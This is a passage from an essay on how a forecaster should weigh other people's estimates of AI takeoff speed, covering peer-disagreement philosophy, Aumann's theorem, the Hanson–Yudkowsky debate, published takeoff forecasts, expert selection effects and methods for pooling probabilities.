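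These cases are convincing when the reader knows what the evidence supports, but neither the forecaster nor her colleague knows this. On Kelly's view, she should stay close to 10% if that was the correct reading of the evidence, and he should stay close to 50% if that was. Both will think they meet the condition, so the view is hard to use as advice, though it may be true about what is rational.

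Kelly says that the balance between evidence and opinion varies from case to case. A proof is such strong evidence that a single doubter shouldn't change one's confidence much, but enough independent peers can outweigh almost any evidence. The direct evidence on takeoff speed is far weaker than a proof, so other people's opinions should count for more than they would in mathematics, as long as those people formed them independently.

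Perhaps more than one response to thin evidence is reasonable. Kelly points out that if one person is 70% confident and another slightly less, and both know that both levels are reasonable, neither has an obvious reason to change. He thinks defenders of equal weight therefore have to make the very strong claim that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence. Christensen finds this claim attractive but doesn't think his position depends on it. He imagines a doctor whose diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment. She can't comfortably order it while saying that her colleague's opposite diagnosis is just as well supported. The difference between 10% and 12% may be harmless in the way Kelly describes, but the difference between 10% and 50% could lead a government to adopt different policies.

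### The charge that the view undermines itself

Many able philosophers reject the equal weight view. Weatherson (2013) observes in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who believes the view must therefore become less confident in it. By the view's own standard, its supporters would have to give it up if enough of their peers rejected it.

Elga accepted much of this. *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010) argues that an unrestricted rule of moving toward one's peers is incoherent when applied to itself. Elga defends a restricted version, in which people move toward their peers on other topics but not on how to respond to disagreement. He argues that any basic rule for forming beliefs has to be dogmatic about its own correctness, and compares it with a consumer magazine that also rates consumer magazines. If the magazine recommended one toaster and also recommended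 a rival magazine that preferred another, it would give readers conflicting advice.

Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, argues that this defence fails and that nobody has given a good reason for the exception. Christensen acknowledged the problem with some humour in an interview with 3:16 AM, saying that he was significantly less confident in conciliationist views than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed them, but probably still more confident than the views themselves allow.

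The equal weight view and its relatives have had a mostly negative reception since 2007, according to *More Hope for Conciliationism*, a recent defence. Several critics, including Kelly in 2010, still accept that a peer's disagreement should usually have some effect. A forecaster who doubts the equal weight view has a reason to move less than halfway towards a colleague's estimate, but little reason to ignore it.

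### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, revise it by the rules of probability as they learn, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities for some event, those probabilities must be equal. A prior is the set of probabilities a person starts with before learning anything. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

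The proof starts from the set of possibilities that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. The first person would report the same probability, *a*, in each of them, since otherwise her figure wouldn't be common knowledge. The event's probability across the whole set is an average of these identical figures, so it is also *a*. The same reasoning gives *b* for the second person. Because the two share a prior, the event has only one probability across the set, so *a* equals *b*.

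Aumann didn't say how people get to that point. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed one way in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982). Suppose two people have a common prior and the number of possibilities is finite. If they take turns announcing their probabilities, and revise them each time, they will agree after a finite number of turns without having to mention their evidence.

Suppose, for example, that Maya and Tom initially consider nine possible futures, numbered 1 to 9, equally likely. Takeoff is fast in futures 3 and 4 and slow in the rest, and the true future is number 1. Maya learns from her research whether the true future is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Tom learns from his whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. Each knows what the other has studied but not what the other found.

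1. Maya knows that the future is 1, 2 or 3. One of these is fast, so she says 1/3.
2. Tom knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, two of which are fast. Maya would also have said 1/3 if she had been in the group 4–6, so her answer doesn't help him, and he says 1/2.
3. Tom's answer tells Maya that the future is between 1 and 4. She knew that already, so she says 1/3 again.
4. This time her answer does help Tom. If the future were 4, Maya would have known that it was in 4–6, learned from him that it was in 1–4, and become certain of a fast takeoff. She didn't, so he rules out future 4 and says 1/3.

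They agree on 1/3, Maya's original estimate, rather than on the midpoint of about 42%. Tom changed his estimate because he learned something about the future from her numbers, not to be polite or because he considered her his equal.

People can agree without having learned everything they could from each other. Suppose Maya sees the result of one fair coin flip, Tom sees the result of another, and both estimate the probability that the results match. Each says 50%, and would have said so whatever their coin showed, so neither learns anything from the other's estimate. If they told each other what they saw, both would be certain of the answer.

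Real forecasters break several of the theorem's assumptions. They don't start with a complete list of possible futures or revise their probabilities exactly as the rules of probability require. They often hear each other's estimates without being sure that others have heard and understood theirs. Some are also forecasting different events, as when one gives a conditional forecast and another an unconditional one.

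The theorem's assumption of a common prior is the biggest problem. Kelly notes that people who share a prior already agree on what any piece of evidence would show, so they can disagree only if they have different information. The theorem therefore doesn't cover two forecasters who have read the same papers and still give estimates of 10% and 50%, because they disagree about what the papers show. It applies better when one of them works at an AI company and has seen unpublished results. Her estimate then reflects information the other forecaster lacks, so he can learn from it even if she isn't free to tell him what she saw.

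The economist Robin Hanson tried to close this gap in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) by asking where priors come from. If two people have different priors because of their genes or upbringing, each can keep hers only by believing that the source of her prior was connected to the truth in a way that the source of the other person's was not. Elga says the equal weight view is similar to Hanson's condition. A forecaster who has always been inclined to expect sudden change might ask herself whether she would trust that inclination in someone else.

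### Two people who knew the theorem

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Both knew Aumann's theorem well. Hanson and Tyler Cowen had argued in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004) that most persistent disagreement is dishonest, because people exaggerate their own ability to reason.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful with hardly any warning. At the start, Hanson put the probability of this below 1% and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky argued mainly that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next. Hanson expected progress to come from many small advances, which firms would sell to and copy from each other, so that no single project would get so far ahead. He did expect growth to accelerate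 enormously, with the world economy perhaps doubling in months or even weeks. That could easily count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's later measure, so Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about the speed of economic change than about whether one project would get far ahead of the rest.

In *What Core Argument?*, one of his last posts in the debate, Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as around sixty doublings of capability in about a week. He said this was far beyond what nearly all AI researchers or growth economists would estimate, and beyond what the usual historical comparisons suggest. Hanson was appealing both to other people's opinions and to a base rate. He didn't see why he should accept the comparisons Yudkowsky preferred, such as the origin of human intelligence.

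Yudkowsky discussed the theorem in his post *The Mechanics of Disagreement*. Suppose one person says there is an 80% chance that a fair coin landed heads. If she reasons well, she must have evidence that favours heads by 4 to 1. If another good reasoner hears this and answers 25%, which is odds of 1 to 3, he must have evidence that favours tails by 12 to 1, and she should accept his 25%. But she should accept it only if he gave her evidence its full weight. If he trusted her less and counted it as only 2 to 1, then his own evidence favours tails by only 6 to 1, and all the evidence together gives odds of 4 to 6 for heads, or 40%.

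Two people can go on disagreeing because each thinks the other trusts himself too much. Yudkowsky thought arguments about this usually turn into psychoanalysis. He wrote that people justify a lasting disagreement by saying that the other person's arguments are plainly wrong, that the other person hasn't taken theirs into account, and that he is biased in his own favour. He warned that creationists say all three about scientists.

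He had suggested in an earlier post that when a disagreement between two careful thinkers outlasts the first exchange, its real sources are probably hard to put into words or hard to admit. They might include professional habits of thought or patterns recognised from experience. Hanson commented that a disagreement need not have one true source, since many considerations can combine to produce an estimate, and these could include the opinions of qualified reviewers.

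They debated the subject again in person in 2011 and still disagreed. The theorem didn't require them to agree, because they didn't share a prior on which past events resemble the arrival of advanced AI. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show that the theorem is useless or that one of them was being stubborn. Elga's account fits them better. They also disagreed about related questions, including how much a few deep insights can achieve and how easily AI projects can share their progress, so each had reasons to doubt that the other was his peer on takeoff. On Hanson's own account of priors, though, each would still have to explain why his starting assumptions were the better ones.

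### How modest a forecaster should be

In autumn 2017 the same issue divided people in the effective altruism and rationalist communities, where much of the discussion of takeoff takes place. Gregory Lewis, a doctor and researcher, argued in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that people should usually pay almost no attention to which view they find most persuasive. He argued that they should instead adopt the view an idealised group of experts would reach, and count themselves as at most one member of that group.

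Some of his reasons are the same as Elga's and Christensen's. He adds that if someone starts from the experts' view and then adjusts it for an argument she finds convincing, she is probably counting the argument twice, because the experts knew about it when they formed their opinions. He thinks people can still work out what they believe "by their own lights", discuss it and do research on it, as long as they keep it separate from the all-things-considered view that they act on.

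Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, published around the same time, argues against this kind of modesty. He proposes asking whether a group of experts has any incentive to get the answer right. The stock market is hard to beat because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it. But Yudkowsky agreed with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was keeping money too tight. He saw no similar pressure on the bank, because its officials wouldn't personally lose anything by being wrong. The bank later changed its policy, and he considered the results good evidence that the critics had been right. He would rather people make many such judgements and test them, to learn how often they are right, than defer by default.

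The example supports him less than it may seem. He sided with some economists against a central bank, so he was choosing between experts, and one success doesn't show how often such choices go wrong. But the example does raise a problem for Lewis, because people need some judgement of their own to decide who the experts are.

Both proposals are harder to apply to takeoff than to most subjects. Lewis's argument about double counting assumes that the experts have already considered the argument in question, and the AI Futures Project doubts that most AI experts have. Yudkowsky's advice depends on feedback, which nobody gets on takeoff speed. Without feedback, Lewis's position seems safer for disagreements among people who have studied takeoff closely, but it is much weaker when the experts have studied something else.

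### When deferring improves expected accuracy

These arguments are about whether disagreement should lead people to change their estimates at all. A separate mathematical question is what a person must believe about an expert before she should simply adopt the expert's estimate.

Elga gives the standard definition of complete deference. A person treats a weather forecaster as an expert if, on learning that the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60%, she would put it at 60% too, and likewise for any other number. If she knows something relevant that the forecaster doesn't (in Elga's example, that she has secretly been seeding the clouds), she should adopt the probability the forecaster would give after learning it. Elga thinks almost nobody deserves such trust, since a forecaster who predicted a rain of eggplants would only convince her that the forecaster was crazy.

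In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Kevin Dorst and four colleagues found a further problem with this standard definition. It leads to contradictions when experts are unsure of their own reliability, as sensible experts are. An established weaker rule avoids the contradictions but allows someone to "defer" to a person whose opinions she expects to be misleading. Their own condition, Total Trust, lies between the two in strength. For a single claim, it requires that someone who learns only that the expert's probability is at least some number *t* should herself have a probability of at least *t*. The full condition applies the same requirement to the expert's estimate of any quantity.

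They proved that Total Trust is equivalent to each of two other conditions. The first is that a person would rather let the expert's opinions settle any decision than use her own. The second is that she expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as hers on every question, by any scoring rule that rewards honesty, as the Brier score does. If she doesn't have Total Trust, there is at least one decision she would rather make using her own opinions.

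Suppose a forecaster whose estimate is 10% is about to hear from an expert. She thinks there is a one-in-nine chance he will say 50%, and that otherwise he will say 5%. If she thinks his numbers are right on average, she expects a Brier score of 0.09 if she stays at 10% and 0.07 if she adopts whatever he says. Lower scores are better, so she should defer to him.

Now suppose she thinks that when he says 50%, the event really happens only 20% of the time. If he does say 50%, she expects these scores:

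| Her answer after hearing 50% | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% (adopt his number) | 0.25 |
| 10% (ignore him) | 0.17 |
| 20% (treat his number as evidence) | 0.16 |

In some cases, adopting another forecaster's estimate would be worse than ignoring it, and moving part of the way toward it is best. A forecaster who began at 10%, heard 50% and settled on 20% may be in this position. She doesn't have Total Trust in the people who say 50%, but she thinks their opinion is some evidence.

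These are all scores she expects given her own beliefs about the expert. If she is wrong about how often he is right, she can satisfy the theorem and still make her forecast worse.

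## Expert opinion on takeoff speed and whose opinion to count

The forecaster who started at 10% needs to know what other people think, and which of them to listen to, before deciding how far to move from that estimate. Many people have argued about whether takeoff will be fast, but few have published a probability, and most of those who have used their own definition of "fast".

### The published estimates

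The oldest figures come from surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked AI experts when machines would reach human level and how fast progress would be after that. In 2022, AI Impacts asked similar questions of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Its survey also described an argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument an "about even" chance of being broadly correct.

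Christiano and Kokotajlo gave their probabilities in late 2021, and Davidson gave his in 2023. Lifland's latest figures come from his AXRP interview, released in August 2026 but apparently recorded some months earlier. The blogger Scott Alexander had listed his by June 2026 in *My AI Opinions*.

The newest entry, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), defines such an explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The figure in the table is a projection of what happens if certain conditions hold.

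| Date | Whose estimate | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 (history) | Median answers to Müller and Bostrom | Time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| 2021 (history) | Christiano | World output doubles in one year with no earlier four-year doubling | About 30% |
| 2021 (history) | Kokotajlo | The same | About 85% |
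| 2022 (history) | Median answers to AI Impacts | Time from machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers to machines vastly better at every profession | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| 2023 (history) | Davidson, main estimate | Time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, if that happens by 2100 | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 3, 80% under 10 |
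| 2023 (history) | Davidson, if AGI takes 100,000 times less computing power to train | The same | 40% under 1 year, 70% under 3, 90% under 10 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Time from automated coder to superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
| June 2026 | Alexander | Time from AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 4, 75% under 10 |
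| June 2026 | Alexander | Time from the same start to AI that could advance technology by a century in one year | 25% under 2 years, 50% under 10, 75% under 50 |
| August 2026 | Lifland on AXRP | Time from automated coder to superintelligence | 50% under 2 years, 80% under about 10 |
| September 2026 | Chan and colleagues | Time from full automation of AI research to AI progress ten times as fast as now | About 1.5 years, if returns to research stay as high as estimated and no other bottleneck appears |

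The rows marked "history" predate the systems that now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and the people who gave those figures may have changed their minds. The forecasting site Metaculus also asks its users how many months will separate the first AGI from the first superintelligence. Users keep revising their answers, so a quoted figure needs a date.

### Which rows can be compared

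Only two people in the table, Christiano and Kokotajlo, answered the same question, and their estimates were 55 points apart. Part of that gap comes from the definition, since Kokotajlo first gave 70% for "fast takeoff" in its intuitive sense and raised it to 85% for Christiano's version. A slow takeoff by Christiano's definition requires AI good enough to double world output over four years, businesses and regulators willing to use it, and nobody reaching superintelligence in the meantime. Kokotajlo thought this combination was unlikely.

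Davidson's figures change just as easily with the tasks he counts. He gave a 25% chance to a takeoff of under a year when he counted tasks across the whole economy, and 10% when he counted only those in AI research. The economy-wide figure is higher because he expects AI to automate its own field first, so AI research would already be going much faster by the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work. Both figures reflect the same beliefs about the future, but a reader who found them in separate places might think two people disagreed.

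Alexander probably expects a slower takeoff than Lifland, although the estimate in his first row looks close to Lifland's. Lifland measures from an AI that has automated only coding, which probably comes before Alexander's starting point, an AI that can do 90% of all knowledge work. Alexander's median is longer despite the later start.

Subtracting one of a forecaster's median dates from another also doesn't give their takeoff speed. On AXRP, Lifland put his median for the automated coder at about 2032 and his median for superintelligence at about 2036. These are four years apart, but his median for the gap is two years. For example, suppose the automated coder is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2045, and superintelligence is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 10 years later. The median gap is two years. The nine possible dates for superintelligence run from 2029 to 2055, and the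 long delays push their median to 2038, six years after the median date for the coder.

Christiano's 30% should also be quoted with its date, not as his current opinion. He said in the same discussion that he would expect a takeoff of about a year if AGI arrived within ten years, and he didn't think the arguments justified even a 20% chance of AGI that soon. He now thinks much faster progress is likely within a year or two.

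The 1.5 years in the last row depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. If AI does all the research and *r* is 1.5, doubling the effort makes the software about 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run about 2.8 times as many AI researchers, and the next doubling comes sooner. If *r* is below 1, each round adds too few researchers to keep up with the growing difficulty of the work, and progress slows.

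Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They describe the data as limited and also report evidence that could make the calculation irrelevant. If research experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the little data available suggests that better software alone can't cause an explosion. Nobody knows whether experiments need to grow that way. So the paper gives the forecaster a better idea of what to argue about, but she can't average its 1.5 years with Lifland's 30%.

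### Who might count as an expert

No established profession studies takeoff. At least five groups have some claim to be the experts, and they would give her different answers.

Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work and where they fail, and surveys reach thousands of them. But training models doesn't teach them what would happen to a field if its workforce grew a hundredfold. Their answers also change with the wording of the question. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't give a 50% chance of full automation of every occupation until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so it's hard to see why the second should take 69 years longer. Answers also depended on whether respondents had to estimate a probability for a given year or a year for a given probability.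 These questions were about dates, but I see no reason to expect more consistent answers about takeoff, which most respondents have probably thought about less.

Growth economists have measured how much more research it takes to keep progress going as the easy discoveries run out, which matters a great deal for takeoff speed. They also know how long businesses take to adopt new technology. But their evidence comes from economies in which people do the research, and the dispute is about what happens when people don't. In the 2021 discussion, one sceptic of economic arguments compared them to judging whether a particle collider could destroy the world by looking at the collider's share of world output. That comparison seems unfair to forecasts like Christiano's, which concern output directly, but it is stronger against using economic history to predict how quickly an AI could learn to design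 a better AI.

Employees of AI companies see results that outsiders don't. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Estimating *r* properly would also require figures on how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, which outsiders mostly lack. An employee who says 50% may be relying on such figures, or may be influenced by her hopes for the company.

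Another group is the general forecasters known as superforecasters, who have done unusually well on hundreds of questions about elections, wars and the economy. They are used to giving probabilities and have little stake in the answer. Their record on AI is much less impressive. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise is weak evidence, but both groups also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks in the tournament, the superforecasters by more.

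The last group is the people who build models of takeoff, such as Davidson, Lifland and Kokotajlo. They know the arguments best and have had to write down their assumptions. But there are very few of them and they work closely together, so the table contains fewer independent opinions than names. Davidson co-wrote the September 2026 paper. Alexander rewrote drafts of *AI 2027* for Kokotajlo and Lifland, and says in *My AI Opinions* that he mostly defers to their project on when AGI will arrive.

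### Selection and money

People who expect takeoff to be fast have more reason to study it. Suppose there are 1,000 AI researchers and 200 of them expect a fast takeoff. If one in ten of those 200 specialises in takeoff, and only one in fifty of the other 800 does, there will be 20 specialists who expect a fast takeoff and 16 who don't. Fast takeoff would then be the view of 56% of specialists but only 20% of the whole field, even though nobody had learned anything by specialising.

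The forecaster could correct for this if she knew how likely each kind of person was to specialise, but nobody has measured that. She also can't just use the 20%, because many of the 800 may have dismissed the idea without looking at it, and specialists may have learned something after they began. It would help to know what each specialist believed at the start, because someone who changed their mind, in either direction, is better evidence than someone who has held the same view since before reading anything.

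Selection also affects studies of expert opinion. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to an interview, and 25 accepted. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops (including one on self-improving models), and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers wanted a range of reasoning and asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them. That method is sensible for their purpose, but the result doesn't show that 80% of AI researchers hold this view.

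Field and colleagues also found that people at the leading AI companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Company staff may know more, but they may also have joined because they already expected explosive growth, or have come to believe in it because their colleagues do and the value of their shares depends on it. Former employees would make an interesting comparison because they have seen the companies from the inside and no longer need to please an employer, but only four took part, and some former employees still hold shares.

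It isn't even clear whether financial interest would push people at AI companies to predict a faster or a slower takeoff. One participant, a startup founder, said that AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to manage what investors expect. A company that seems about to automate research attracts investors, but one that says its product might escape human control invites regulation. The company employees who co-wrote the September 2026 paper signed it in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report. The same report lists the paper's proposals, which include auditors inside AI companies and limits on how fast capabilities may grow. Those would be odd things to ask for if the employees only wanted to raise money, although large companies sometimes welcome rules that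 small competitors can't afford to follow.

The forecaster should probably discount company staff somewhat, but she can't do it by a formula. She should discount their general impressions more than their specific claims, because others will eventually be able to check a claim such as the 26%. Academics have interests too. A professor who has said for years that AI is overhyped would be embarrassed to change her mind.

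### Yudkowsky's record

If credentials don't settle whom to trust, past predictions might. The best-known argument about this concerns Yudkowsky, who by 2022 was saying that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried that newcomers were adopting this view out of respect for Yudkowsky. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

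He gave examples of what he considered dramatic and overconfident predictions:

- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. He expected it to lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he apparently thought that his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In the 2008 debate with Hanson, he pictured a few programmers with a modest amount of computing power finding some deep insights and creating an AI that rewrote its own code. When Hanson pressed him, he said that economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week.

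Garfinkel found the reasons for the last prediction very weak. Two of them were that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte and that a small change in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. He also thought that progress since 2008 had favoured Hanson, who had put more weight on computing power and data.

The first two predictions failed. The third combines a claim about how people will build advanced AI with a claim about how fast it will then improve, and only the first claim has been tested. Companies now spend a larger share of American output on AI than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme took together, so Yudkowsky's picture of a few programmers in a basement looks wrong. He could still be right about the speed, because no AI has yet taken over all of AI research, and until one does, nobody will know how quickly it improves. Garfinkel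 acknowledged that the third case was disputable. He also said he had picked the examples to make a point and that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that the conclusion was plainly false. Yudkowsky had seen the importance of AI risk decades before most people. In Ngo's view, anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and other people's records look cleaner mainly because they never made big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought the main benefit of deferring to someone is learning which ideas to take seriously, and that the person's exact probabilities matter much less.

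He also pointed out that records are hard to compare because some people publicly state their independent impressions, while others state all-things-considered views that they have already moved toward everybody else's. The second kind of person will look better calibrated even if she has contributed nothing. People who then defer to her because of her record are relying on views she adjusted to match other people's.

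Garfinkel didn't dispute that Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker, but answered that whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve unusual weight is a separate question. He said the community already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of disaster was nearer 5% or 99%.

For someone who has to put a number on takeoff, I think Garfinkel is asking the right question. 

A person can have the best ideas in a field and still assign bad probabilities to them. Ngo's point about independent impressions weakens the evidence, because Yudkowsky may never have meant his confident statements as probabilities for others to adopt, but that is also a reason not to adopt them. The forecaster can use his arguments about self-improvement in her own reasoning and give his confidence no more weight than another specialist's.

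After the discussion, Garfinkel published a list of things he would change. He said his main conclusion needed more support because he had never properly weighed the failed predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insight. He also said he should have explained how he found the examples. A few years earlier he had read a lot of old papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions, and he used the cases that came to mind first. He narrowed his claim about takeoff to say that in the early or mid-2000s it was unreasonable to be very confident of a fast one, because the arguments still had gaps. He wasn't claiming that experts now agreed on a slow takeoff.

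Garfinkel stood by his view that Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias toward dramatic predictions, and that being early doesn't make someone reliable, since the first person to take a theory seriously may just be easily convinced. He still thought that pioneers deserve somewhat more deference than others, all else equal. He also gave some credit to people who were dismissive at first and later changed their minds, such as the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, who explained in writing why he had been wrong about AI risk.

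### How well forecasters predicted AI progress in 2025

Picking examples from one person's past can always be called unfair, so a better test is to ask many people the same questions in advance. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, did this for 2025 with 421 forecasters, and Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The starting values for the first, second and fifth rows date from after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

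| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (a human expert baseline scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
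| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast was very close on two of the benchmarks, too low on two and somewhat too high on one. It was far too low on revenue, partly because the starting value was out of date; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold.

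The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, but OpenAI did raise it. They overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem.

The group underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, even though its members weren't sceptics. The AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half of the group expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%.

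The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar judgement about a different panel, saying in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. A forecaster who plans to move her estimates toward such a panel's should allow for that error. But the error concerns progress so far, so it is more direct evidence for an earlier AGI than for a faster takeoff. An expert who was 20% too low on a benchmark isn't necessarily 20% too low on the chance of superintelligence within a year.

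Being good at one-year questions may not make someone good at forecasting takeoff. Epoch AI compared the scores of forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 with the scores of those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. People with later dates don't always expect slower progress on benchmarks. Some, such as Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, think benchmarks are a poor guide to how soon AI can replace workers. If Erdil and Lifland expect the same benchmark scores, we can't use those scores to tell which of them is right about how soon AI can replace workers.

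Two forecasters who disagree about takeoff, one thinking *r* is 0.8 and the other 1.5, can make identical forecasts for next year's benchmarks because the difference matters only once AI does most of the research. A forecaster who failed badly on such questions would deserve less weight, but if both did well, their scores can't show which one to believe about takeoff.

Other questions would be more informative, such as how much AI will be speeding up an AI company's research in a year's time, or how quickly AI will improve at choosing experiments. On AXRP, Lifland called the second the most important input to his view of a fast intelligence explosion and said that essentially nobody had studied it in public. Forecasters would need a few years to build a track record on questions like these, and takeoff might happen before then.

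### Whether to trust the consensus

The AI Futures Project doesn't rely on expert opinion about AGI because it considers that opinion divided and mostly not well thought out, citing the 69-year gap between the two survey answers. It thinks even less work has been done on what happens after AI automates AI research, so it builds its own models and uses its own judgement.

They are right that the surveys are a poor guide. If rewording a question moves the median by decades, the median can't reflect a considered belief. Surveying more people doesn't help, because averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but the wording pushes everyone in the same direction.

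The strongest reply is that even if all of this is true, the people who have thought deeply may be no more accurate. Thinking for longer makes people more reliable if they find out when they are wrong, and on takeoff nobody does. The project's own history partly supports this. Its December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. The team says that improvements to the modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. The old model hadn't properly allowed for research getting harder, and it had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the years before it could fully automate coding. Some corrections came from outside the project. Lifland told AXRP that a reader named Peter Johnson had helped him see problems with the model before titotal published the longer critique.

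The authors could answer that they found out about these mistakes because they had written the model down, whereas a survey respondent who types "10%" into a box will never learn what was wrong with that estimate. This is a good defence of modelling but a weaker defence of relying on one group's models, since people outside the group noticed some of the errors first.

The forecaster could look for people who have studied takeoff as closely as the AI Futures Project and come to different conclusions, but this is harder than it sounds. Alexander writes that the smartest people he knows of with late timelines are at Epoch, but he still can't work out why they don't expect AI to start improving itself rapidly soon. He thought the main reason was that they expect businesses to adopt AI slowly, until someone from Epoch told him it wasn't. If Alexander can't work out their reasons after following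 the subject for years and helping to write its most famous scenario, a newcomer who averages the opinions of the best-known names will probably leave out the best case against their views.

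## How to combine one's own estimate with those of others

A forecaster who has decided whom to listen to still has to combine their estimates and her own into one. Suppose her independent impression is that a takeoff of under a year has a 2% chance. Four other people, who use the same definition and assume the same conditions, say 30%, 30%, 50% and 90%. Statisticians call a formula for merging such numbers a pool. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classifies pools proposed by then and includes an annotated bibliography.

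### Two ways to average

The simplest formula is the linear pool, an ordinary weighted average. If the first person's probability is p₁ and her weight is w₁, and so on for all n people, with weights that add up to 1, then

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The log-odds pool takes its weighted average on a different scale. The log-odds of a probability p, written L(p) here, is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The formula is

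L(P) = w₁L(p₁) + w₂L(p₂) + … + wₙL(pₙ)

and the last step is to convert L(P) back into a probability. On this scale 50% is 0, 30% is −0.85, 90% is 2.20 and 2% is −3.89. For the five estimates, the two pools give these answers:

| Weights | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth on each person | 40% | 34% |
| Half on the forecaster, one-eighth on each of the others | 26% | 13% |

The gap comes from the forecaster's 2%, which is only a little further from 50% than 90% is in percentage points, but nearly twice as far in log-odds. Her estimate therefore lowers the average more when log-odds are used, and the effect grows with the weight she gives it.

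The log-odds pool is also sensitive to differences between small probabilities. If the forecaster had said 0.1% instead of 2%, the linear pool with equal weights would still give 40%, but the log-odds pool would drop from 34% to 22%. If she had said 0%, the log-odds pool would give 0% whatever the others thought. This sensitivity is reasonable when people can tell 2% from 0.1%, as an insurer with records of thousands of house fires can, but nobody has shown that they can do this for takeoff.

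*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear pool using an example in which one expert says 1% and another says 10%. The log-odds pool gives 3.2% and the linear pool gives 5.5%. If a listener thinks that one of the two experts has the right probability but has no idea which, the law of total probability gives her 5.5%. The log-odds pool makes more sense if she thinks that both experts are estimating the same quantity, each with some random error on the log-odds scale.

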